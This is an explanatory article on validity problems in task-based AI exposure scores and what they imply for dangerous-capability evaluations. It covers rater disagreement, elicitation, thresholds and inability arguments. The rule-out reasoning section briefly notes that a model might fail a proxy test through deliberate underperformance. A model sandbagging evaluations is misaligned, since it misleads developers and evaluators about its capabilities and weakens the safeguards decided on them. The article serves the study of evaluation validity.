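# Validity problems in task-based AI exposure measures and what they imply for dangerous-capability evaluations

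## How are the two kinds of score built?

An AI exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work an AI system could do or speed up. Labour economists build these scores by rating each job's tasks and adding up the ratings. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum rely on task-based exposure measures to describe which workers AI may affect, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi note in *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026). A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers and outside testers run these evaluations, mostly before a model's release, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs.

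Economists and safety evaluators both want to know what effects a technology will have, and neither group can observe them in advance. So they list tasks, judge how the technology performs on each one, and infer its wider effects from the results. Economists do this largely because they lack data. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* says that nobody has detailed measurements of how workers use AI, so exposure scores stand in for them. Safety evaluators do it because they would rather not wait for the outcome. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that aviation and nuclear power learned safety partly from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which leaves little room for learning that way.

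### Exposure scores

Economists disagree about details, but the core idea, in the wording of GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, is that a task is exposed if AI can be meaningfully helpful for completing it. One job is more exposed than another if a larger share of its tasks is exposed.

The tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. According to the O\*NET Resource Center's *O\*NET 31.0 Database*, the current version has 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. The department surveys people who do the jobs and, in some cases, also consults occupation experts. A task statement is a line of text. One for computer systems engineers describes monitoring system operation to detect potential problems.

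O\*NET also has 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general and can be shared by several occupations. Cashing cheques in a casino and e-mailing order confirmations from an online shop both fall under the activity of executing sales or other financial transactions, though only the first needs a person at a counter. A researcher who rates activities gives both jobs the same score for it.

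Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, turned this material into what became the standard set of exposure scores (a journal version followed in 2024). Their rubric turns on time. A rater imagines a worker doing the task with a large language model (LLM) to hand, and judges whether the task would take at most half as long at equivalent quality. "Equivalent" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The rater then picks a label:

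- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, at least halves the time.
- E2: the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

(Raters used a further label, E3, for tasks that depend on image capabilities. Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their analyses.)

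The 50% threshold is a convention. Eloundou and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because annotators could interpret it easily. They also guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates, which was a reason to set it high. Under this threshold, a task on which an LLM saves 40% of the time counts as unexposed, unless software could push the saving past half.

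Human annotators labelled the work activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4 labelled every pairing of task and occupation. Both judged from short written descriptions what an LLM could do, and no model attempted the tasks. This is probably the largest practical difference from a safety evaluation.

To get from labels to a score for an occupation, someone has to decide what an E2 is worth. Write the score as a weighted sum

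score = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where the weights wᵢ of an occupation's tasks add up to one, and vᵢ is 1 for an E1 task, 0 for an E0 task and δ for an E2 task. Eloundou and colleagues report the result for three values of δ. With δ = 0 they call the score α, with δ = 0.5 they call it β, and with δ = 1 they call it ζ. They treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and β is the one they mostly use.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. Then α is 3/10, or 0.3; β is (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.5; and ζ is (3 + 4)/10, or 0.7. Even when the raters agree on every task, the job's exposure ranges from 30% to 70% depending on the measure.

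The task weights are a second choice of the same kind. O\*NET marks some tasks as "core" and others as "supplemental", and in most of their occupation scores Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight. Suppose that the three E1 tasks in the example are supplemental and the other seven are core. The weights become 1/17 and 2/17, and α, β and ζ drop to about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.65. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by an estimate of the time that workers spend on them, which they derive from O\*NET's survey answers on relevance and frequency. (Eloundou and colleagues concede that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gives some odd results. Barbers come out as fairly exposed.)

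Changing δ affects the published figures about as much as it affects the toy example. By the human ratings, 2.3% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed under α, 21.6% under β and 47.3% under ζ. The much-quoted finding that around 19% of US workers are in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed uses β. By the human ratings, that share is 3% if only the model counts, and up to 49% if all the imagined software counts in full.

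Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the index in 2026 with seven openly available models as raters, and found that their labels differed from the 2023 ones mostly on exposure that needs further software (E2). Their index, once calibrated to records of actual AI use, gave fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when they gave E2 half credit, and more when they gave it none. They describe the weight as a choice "that no data can settle". That seems right, because α covers what a worker could do now with a chatbot, ζ covers what would be possible once all the tools had been built, and survey data can't establish which of the two an economist ought to care about.

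The labels also reflect the AI systems of their time. Raters in 2023 had in mind a model from the GPT-3.5 generation that handled text and code. Mouchel and colleagues tell their raters to imagine an agent that browses the web and works in office software with the worker's own access. A task can therefore move from E2 to E1 between the two rubrics even if no one's view of the task has changed. The old scores are still widely used. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace them through a series of studies from 2024 to 2026, and complain that these studies have not always repeated the original paper's caveats.

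Other designs start from different evidence.

- Ability-based scores begin with what a worker has to be good at. Felten and colleagues, whose method *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises, surveyed 2,000 people in the US on whether various AI applications could serve for each of 52 O\*NET abilities, and derived scores for 774 occupations.
- Patent-based scores, such as Webb's from 2020, compare the wording of AI patents with the wording of task descriptions.
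- Usage-based scores count what people already do with AI: Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic match conversations with the company's model Claude to O\*NET tasks.
- An older approach, that of Frey and Osborne, labels some occupations by hand and has a classifier label the rest.

These scores share a name but are not fully interchangeable. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) uses both β and the ability-based score and converts them to a common scale, but warns that this does not make them equivalent in the technology they cover. The scores are also not all independent of one another. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task can get a positive score in the Claude-based measure only if its Eloundou score is at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 labelled E0 in 2023 therefore scores zero, however many people use Claude for it.

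A few newer projects have AI systems attempt the work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) uses a survey by Mertens and colleagues in which workers rated AI responses to specific instances of O\*NET tasks from occupations they knew. This method is close to how a safety evaluation works. The survey's August 2026 extract contains 45,796 ratings.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Safety evaluators have no ready-made task list like O\*NET, so they write their own, starting from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with an AI system and by what route. The next steps vary between developers, but their policies share a basic structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists capability thresholds among the shared elements. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer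 has said that stronger safeguards are required. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is a reasonable example of the process.

Google DeepMind starts with areas of risk. The misuse areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A further area covers AI research done by AI, together with models that act against their developers' intentions. For each area, the company works out the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to take one. It calls that set a Critical Capability Level. The threshold is therefore derived from the threat model before any testing. Since April, the company has also had a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that might appear earlier.

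Evaluators then choose the tasks. They cannot let a model attack a real hospital's network or coach volunteers through growing a pathogen, so they use a proxy task, which is a safer or cheaper substitute for the harmful one. For a cyberattack, the proxy might be a practice network with planted weaknesses. For a biological weapon, it might be a set of questions about laboratory problems, or harmless lab work that requires some of the same skills. Google DeepMind calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and ties them to the scenarios from its threat models.

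A model's score on such a task depends on how hard the evaluators try to get its best performance through prompts, tools and further training. This effort is called elicitation. Google DeepMind aims to give the model enough computing time and suitable scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps), so that the test covers both the bare model and the systems people will probably build with it. Outside testers often have less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that testers who can use only the commercially released version may never see a model's full ability, because its guardrails interfere.

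When evaluators elicit a model's capabilities, they face a version of the E2 problem, because they have to decide how much credit to give the model for what it could do with better software around it. Economists pick a weight, while evaluators try to build the software and see how the model performs with it. This is more work and gives much better evidence, but an attacker might build something better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and says its evaluations therefore have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

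Grading can be trivial or very hard. On a practice network, a script can check whether the model reached the protected file. Advice on a failed experiment needs a rater, such as a biologist or another language model with a marking scheme.

Google DeepMind compares the results with a critical level and a lower alert threshold, which it sets to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely, with internal and outside experts "as needed", and prepares a response plan. If the company concludes that the model has reached a critical level for misuse, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model to outsiders. That judgement takes into account security measures, which protect the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) against theft, and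 deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, which limit what users can do with the model. If the model has reached none of the critical levels, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

Stelling and colleagues describe the general form as an if-then rule in which, if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another. The risk threshold is often vague. All twelve companies in their review scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the thresholds often rest on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree,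 to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic says it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed such a threshold, so somebody still has to decide which test results count as crossing it.

### Rule-out reasoning

When a developer declares a model safe because it did badly on tests, the developer assumes that any model able to do the harmful task could also do an easier proxy task. Since the model failed the proxy task, the developer concludes that it can't do the harmful one. Evaluators call this ruling out a capability, and safety researchers call a safety argument based on it an inability argument.

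This inference is valid, but it rests on two premises that may be false. First, a model capable of the harm would pass the proxy test. If a model could cause the harm without using the tested skill, failing the test is little evidence that it can't. Second, the model failed because it lacks the ability, not because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose evaluators initially put the chance that a model has the dangerous capability at 20%. A model without it fails the proxy 90% of the time, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time if the testers elicit it well. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability falls to (0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.4%. If sloppy testing makes a model with the capability fail half the time, the chance after a failure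 is about 12%, even though the test report would look identical.

A model that passes an easy proxy test might still be unable to do the harder task, but evaluators can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe. OpenAI was in this position with its model Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

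OpenAI responded to the doubt alone by tightening security, monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, and pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had designated at that level. By then the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

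Set side by side, the two procedures look like this:

| Step | Exposure score | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | O\*NET, a survey-based list of what workers do | A threat model of how someone could cause harm |
| What raters or graders look at | Usually a written description of the task | A model's attempt at a proxy task |
| Credit for extra software | A weight on E2: 0, 0.5 or 1 | Elicitation: evaluators build tools and try them |
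| Rating | A person or an LLM picks a label | A script, an expert or an LLM grades the attempt |
| Combining the results | Weighted average over an occupation's tasks | Test results plus expert judgement |
| What happens to the result | Economists compare occupations | The developer compares it with a threshold and decides on safeguards |

### Reliability and validity

Exposure scores and capability scores are both numbers or verdicts that stand for something nobody can observe directly. Mouchel and colleagues say that the validity of exposure scores has to be shown rather than assumed, and the same is true of capability scores. Measurement theory has separate names for the ways a score can be good or bad.

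Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) had models score every O\*NET task statement for how much of the work consists of producing a first version rather than checking one. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the score correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders who worked blind, but the coders disagreed substantially among themselves. An average of four coders' scores can be stable even when individual scores are not, so it matters whether a study reports agreement with the average or between individual coders.

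A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for, not something correlated with it. A count of Claude conversations about legal work is a good measure of how much people use Claude for that work, but it would be a poor measure of what AI can do for lawyers, because many of them use specialised legal services that Anthropic cannot see. This would be true even if the count were perfectly reliable. Critics of biology tests for AI models similarly question whether a high score reflects the ability to help with a weapon or only knowledge of biology.

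A score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome measured independently of it. If occupations that scored high in 2023 had lost more jobs by 2026 than occupations that scored low, the score would have some criterion validity for job loss. The Claude-based measure is not a fully independent check on the Eloundou scores, because those 2023 scores determine which tasks can register any use in it.

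Incremental validity is whether a score predicts an outcome better than a simpler measure already does. Lund and colleagues report an example from Frank and colleagues (2025), who combined five established exposure measures to predict unemployment risk across occupations. The combination explained 29.8% of the variation on its own. Added to a model that already contained education, skills and region, it explained a further 18 percentage points. So roughly 12 of its 30 points were information that economists could have had without any AI exposure score. (Eighteen points is still a lot. Gan found that his own score added only modest power beyond work activities that O\*NET already rates.)

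### Ranking and thresholds

Most economists who use exposure scores use them to rank occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) sorts occupations into fifths by their Eloundou scores, and the averages for broad occupational groups range from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* standardises the scores and reports the difference in working conditions associated with one standard deviation more exposure. Neither use depends on the level of the scores, because halving every score would leave each occupation in the same fifth and with the same standardised value.

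The absolute level of the scores matters when someone counts the workers above a cut-off, as in the 19% figure, and such counts are fragile. According to a summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), three recent models that applied the Eloundou rubric to the same tasks produced average exposure scores ranging from 0.14 to 0.51. If one rater simply scored everything higher than another, the ranking might change little, but the number of workers above the cut-off would still change substantially.

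Nearly all capability evaluations are of the fragile kind. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a proxy test, and weak elicitation lowers every model's score by ten points. The models are still ranked correctly, but one that should have scored 55% scores 45%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Random error is also a bigger problem for the developer than for an economist studying some 900 occupations. The economist can tolerate a fair amount of noise in each score, because much of it averages out across the sample and the rest mostly makes a real pattern look weaker. The developer is deciding whether to release a single model, so there is no sample to average over.

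## How much does an exposure score depend on the rater?

Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched their human annotators' on 65.6% of tasks. That is clearly better than the roughly 39% expected by chance, given how often each side used E0, E1 and E2. But about one task in three got a different label depending on whether a person or GPT-4 rated it.

Agreement was weakest on E1, the label for what a worker could do with a chatbot alone. The correlation between GPT-4's E1 labels and the humans' was 0.22. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but both gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks. Raters assigning E1 at random at that rate would have agreed about 75% of the time, mostly because neither picked it.

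These figures probably overstate GPT-4's agreement with human raters a little, because Eloundou and colleagues had already adjusted its copy of the rubric to bring its labels closer to human ones. When they gave GPT-4 a second version of the rubric, its two sets of labels matched on 76.0% of tasks. They reported that the results were sensitive to the rubric's wording, the order of the prompt, the examples, the level of detail and the definitions of key terms. They concluded that neither the human labels nor GPT-4's should be treated as the ground truth for the other.

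The human annotators were the researchers and people who had reviewed GPT models' outputs for OpenAI, so they knew language models well but not most of the occupations. When they labelled a work activity, they mostly didn't know which occupations it came from. Eloundou and colleagues also noticed that humans and GPT-4 tended to disagree about meetings and negotiations, where an LLM helps only if several people change their habits; counselling and decisions, where rules or norms call for human judgement; and tasks like making reservations, which older software already does. Two raters could agree about what an LLM can do and still label these tasks differently, because the rubric doesn't specify what to assume about habits, rules and existing tools.

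### One rubric, several models

The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* points out that most of the well-known studies of AI and jobs rely on GPT-4's labels. An obvious check is to give the same rubric to other models. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) did this with three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, on the same tasks.

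*What Jobs Can AI Learn* reports that pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels. The models' mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) cites the first study's Cohen's kappa of 0.36 between Gemini and Claude, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

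(The 14% to 51% range circulates in two versions. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, gives it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives it as the share of the average job's tasks, and says that the share of "high risk" occupations ran from 3% to 51%. The working paper's abstract describes a gap in mean exposure, so the university's version seems to be the right one.)

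Claude's and Gemini's ratings differ on particular jobs as well as in overall generosity, and standardising the scores corrects only for the difference in generosity. The Financial Times reports that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores.

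Yin and colleagues then checked whether the choice of model changes what economists conclude about employment. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed workers or places. In individual-level data, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between models, while in county-level data the estimate was either significantly negative or insignificantly positive, depending on the model. The opinion piece describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains. That slightly overstates the county result, because an insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no effect. It would be fairer to say that one model yields losses and another yields no detectable effect. Even so, a study that used only one model could have reached a different conclusion with another.

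Yin and colleagues call the underlying problem non-classical measurement error. Classical error is noise unrelated to the true value, and in a simple regression it makes a real relationship look weaker. An error concentrated on managers can be worse, because it can bias the estimate in either direction. If a rater scores managers too high and their employment rises or falls for an unrelated reason, the regression will attribute the change to AI.

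GPT-5 rated jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, and the Financial Times reports that Yin attributes some of the increase to newer models knowing more about what AI can do. But according to the same article, of the models tested, GPT-4 came closest to measured real-world use. Gemini 2.5, which is also newer than GPT-4, gave the lowest scores of the three newer models. Northwestern quotes Yin and her co-authors as saying that economists can't update the scores by running the old rubric on a new model, because this would add a systematic bias relative to the original scores. An economist who did so couldn't tell how much of any change in exposure between 2023 and 2026 came from switching the rater.

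Exposure scores based on real conversations with AI instead of ratings depend on which platform supplied the data, because the users of any one platform aren't a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, kept the research design fixed and changed only the platform. The estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9, and data from one vendor's consumer and enterprise channels gave effects with opposite signs.

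### Stable rankings and unstable levels

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the most detailed account of how much the rater matters. Nine models rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or carrying heavy objects, in each of 25 broad occupational groups. The paper calls these 1,100 combinations "cells". Five of the models came from OpenAI, three from Google, and the ninth was GLM 5.2.

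Henseke and colleagues made two changes to Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. A task counts as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by 25%, not 50%, and the model assigns a probability to each label instead of picking one. A model might give "analysing complex problems" in some occupation a 40% chance of being E0, 30% of E1 and 30% of E2. With half credit for E2, the activity's score in that occupation is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45. Henseke and colleagues then weighted each activity by how important workers in the British Skills and Employment Surveys said it was. This gave each of the 5,784 workers in the 2023–24 survey nine exposure scores, one from each model.

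The nine models ranked the cells in broadly similar orders, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But the scores themselves differed widely. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 was under 0.1% using one model's scores and 38% using another's.

This spread is much wider than the spread in the averages, which ran only from 0.29 to 0.46, because most jobs have similar scores. Under one of the models, the standard deviation across workers was about 0.1. If scores followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, moving the average from 0.29 to 0.46 would raise the share of workers above 0.5 from about 2% to about 34%.

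Changing the rubric's time threshold has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50% for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the two rankings of cells still correlated at 0.90. The average score rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.39. It shouldn't have risen if the model applied the threshold literally, since any task that meets the 50% threshold also meets the 25% one. Instead, the scores mostly moved closer together. Perhaps the model was rating something like general suitability for AI, and the percentage in the rubric only loosely influenced its answers.

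Ledingham and colleagues had eight models score 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts and averaged the results. They then multiplied exposure by salaries, which gave £7.5 billion of technically exposed work, about 36% of a £21.1 billion pay bill. They say this is not an estimate of savings. An average of eight models is better than one model's score, but the true figure may not be near that average. If individual models disagreed as widely on these tasks as they did in Yin and colleagues' study, their estimates would range from about £3 billion to nearly £11 billion.

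The rankings depend less on the rater, at least for large groups of occupations. In Henseke and colleagues' data, the two more skilled groups rank 37 percentile points above the two less skilled ones, and the gap is at least 31 points with every model. The ranks of single occupations vary more. Among 78 occupations, research and development managers rank anywhere from 1st to 11th depending on the model, and media professionals from 1st to 15th (partly because the survey contains few of them). The scores are therefore good enough to conclude that professionals are more exposed than warehouse workers, but they are a poor basis for advising someone on whether to become a journalist.

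According to Northwestern, Yin said that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.74 and up. The discrepancy is probably partly because Yin and colleagues' raters had to choose a single label for each specific O\*NET task, while Henseke and colleagues' raters gave probabilities for general activities. Some of those activities are easy to rank, and all nine models put physical strength and stamina at the very bottom.

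The rubric matters as well. Henseke and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original Eloundou rubric, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under the new one. Any two of the nine models agreed better than that when they shared a rubric. (A rubric with only three possible scores produces many ties, which accounts for some of the drop.)

Other studies suggest that raters agree more when the question is more concrete. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* scores how feasible it would be for AI to learn a task by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Three models' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks. Across occupations, the main model's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of each other model, presumably because some disagreements about single tasks cancel out within a job. One model still scored higher on average, at 33.1 compared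 with about 29 for the other two. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job adverts, used fourteen models to score several properties of work. The reliability of a single model was 0.92 for hands-on manual skill, 0.81 for LLM exposure and 0.57 for "human complementarity", the vaguest of these three.

### Seeds, prompts, versions and vendors

Henseke and colleagues also measured how much each part of the rating process contributes to the disagreement. They changed one part at a time and calculated an intraclass correlation. This measure of reliability ignores any constant difference in level between raters, and here it equals 1 when all the ratings order the cells identically.

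| What varied | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Number of ratings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Seed only (GPT-4o) | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |

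The random seed, which controls the chance element in a model's output, contributes least to disagreement between scores. Running the same model again gives nearly the same ranking, and setting its temperature to zero to remove the randomness makes almost no difference. A researcher who calls scores reliable because five runs of one model gave similar results has not tested the larger sources of disagreement.

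Switching between versions of Google's model changes the ranking about as much as switching between vendors. Naming only "Gemini" as the rater is therefore not enough, and a panel with one model from each company would still miss a lot of the variation. The prompt result comes from testing fairly mild changes, such as simpler wording or fewer worked examples, on a single model, so other prompt changes could well matter more.

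Scores can also change when the same prompts are rerun. Henseke and colleagues cite the UK Standard Skills Classification, an official scheme that Skills England built largely with language models. Its scores differed significantly between runs, and the agency had to revise its scoring procedure.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Using several raters and averaging their scores helps, but only with some kinds of error. Henseke and colleagues explain why with a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, the rating that rater r gives to a cell is

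G(r) = G\* + b + d(r) + u(r)

- G\* is the cell's true exposure, which nobody observes.
- b is an error that all raters share.
- d(r) is a systematic tendency of rater r, which it may have in common with other models from the same vendor or of the same version.
- u(r) is whatever is peculiar to this rater and this cell, including the luck of a particular run.

Averaging over m raters gives

average = G\* + b + (average of d) + (average of u)

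The u terms can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel. If they are independent and equally large, averaging over m raters divides their typical size by the square root of m, so nine raters cut it to a third. The d terms also cancel, but only to the extent that the panel includes models from different vendors and versions, since five OpenAI models may all err in the same direction. The shared error b is the same in every rating, so averaging does not reduce it.

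Suppose a cell has a true exposure of 0.30 and the raters share an error of 0.10. Three raters have individual errors (d and u together) of +0.06, −0.04 and −0.02, so their ratings are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.38. The average is 0.40, which is still 0.10 too high even though the individual errors cancel. If the true exposure were 0.40 and there were no shared error, the same individual errors would produce the same three ratings. No calculation that uses only the ratings can distinguish these two cases, however many raters there are.

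This is why high reliability figures need careful reading. In Henseke and colleagues' panel, 75% of the variation in ratings is between cells and 25% comes from the raters. Of the raters' part, 11% is due to the vendor, 17% to the version and 72% to the particular pairing of rater and cell. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, says that if one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

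kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.75 and k = 9, this is 6.75/7, or 0.96. That value overstates how well the models measure exposure if they share a bias that is larger for some cells than for others, because the bias is part of the 75% and the formula treats it as signal. The same reservation applies to the consensus of the fourteen models in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, which reaches 0.95 to 0.99.

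A shared bias is quite plausible. Language models learn from text that includes years of articles and reports about which jobs AI threatens, so they may all repeat the prevailing opinion. For similar reasons, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that raters should work from evidence about each task instead of a model's prior assumptions. Human raters can also share an error, whether they are labelling occupations, as in Frey and Osborne's study, or forecasting the result of a laboratory experiment.

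Henseke and colleagues tested indirectly for a bias that language models share but people lack. Such a bias should make the nine-model index correlate better with the GPT-4 scores from Eloundou and colleagues than with the human scores from the same study. The two correlations are almost equal, at 0.753 and 0.758. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is weaker because Eloundou and colleagues tuned GPT-4's prompt to match human labels. The comparison also can't detect a bias that people and models have in common.

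They also checked whether newer models, which may have read about how people use AI, shift their ratings towards those uses. Of six comparisons between generations, one showed a significant shift towards tasks that people bring to Claude. Average scores showed no general rise. Over three generations, the average for Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then to 0.29, while the average for OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models give higher scores because they know more about AI.

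Espinal Maya (2026) is more optimistic in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, treating disagreement between models as classical error, which economists know how to correct. The correction uses one model's scores as an instrument for another's. Roughly, it estimates the relationship from the part of the scores that both models agree on. In a wage regression with scores from Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, this raised the coefficient on the exposure-like score from 0.080 to 0.100, about what one would expect if noise had been weakening it.

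The method requires the two models' errors to be independent, but Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company. On 114 tasks that three models scored, the two Claude models correlated at 0.77, while their correlations with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were only 0.41 and 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. This looks backwards, because models from one family may agree more by making the same mistakes, which the method would then count as truth. Raters from different vendors provide a harder and less misleading test, though even they may share b.

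### Carrying disagreement into an estimate

To test whether exposed jobs lost pay, Henseke and colleagues run the same regression nine times, once with each model's scores. They report all nine results, then combine them with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data. Averaging the scores and running one regression would reduce the noise, but it would also hide the disagreement among the raters.

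The pooled estimate is the plain average of the m coefficients. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the average of the squared standard errors, which measures sampling uncertainty. B is the variance of the coefficients across raters. The factor (1 + 1/m) adjusts for having only m raters. The square root of T is the pooled standard error.

In a small example of the formula, three raters' scores give coefficients of −0.10, −0.04 and +0.02, each with a standard error of 0.03.

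- The pooled estimate is −0.04.
- W is 0.03², or 0.0009.
- The coefficients differ from their average by −0.06, 0 and +0.06, so B is (0.0036 + 0 + 0.0036)/2, or 0.0036.
- T is 0.0009 + (4/3) × 0.0036, or 0.0057, and the pooled standard error is about 0.075.

An economist using only the first rater's scores would have reported a significant fall of 0.10, more than three times its standard error. The pooled estimate is −0.04, with a standard error nearly twice as large, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. Disagreement between raters accounts for 0.0048 of the total variance of 0.0057, or 84%. If the three raters' coefficients had been −0.05, −0.04 and −0.03, the pooled estimate would have been the same, but the standard error would have been about 0.032 and the share of variance due to rater disagreement 13%.

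Henseke and colleagues' two main applications resemble these two cases. The first uses pay data on 279,709 employees. Relative to 2022, pay from 2023 to early 2026 was about 2% lower for each interquartile-range increase in exposure, which is the distance between a job a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three quarters of the way up. The choice of model hardly affects this result. The estimate is negative and significant with all nine models, ranging from −0.018 to −0.023 log points (0.01 log points is roughly 1%), and rater disagreement makes up about 5% of the pooled variance. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since well before ChatGPT, however, so AI isn't necessarily the cause.

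In the second application, which uses online job adverts, all nine models initially show new adverts falling after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. When Henseke and colleagues allow for a separate trend in jobs suited to remote work, the pooled estimate changes from −0.137 to +0.094 and the models no longer agree. Seven give significant positive estimates, as high as +0.167 with GPT-5.5's scores. The estimates from Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores (−0.015) and GPT-4o's (−0.008) are not significant. A researcher who used only one model could therefore have published either a precise positive effect or no significant effect, depending on the model.

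Applying the formula to the nine published coefficients gives W of about 0.00009 and B of about 0.0042. T is then about 0.0048 and the pooled standard error is 0.069, about seven times the standard error in a typical single-rater regression. Disagreement between raters makes up 98% of the variance. The ordinary standard errors are similar in the two applications, about 0.007 for pay and 0.009 for adverts, so nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the raters.

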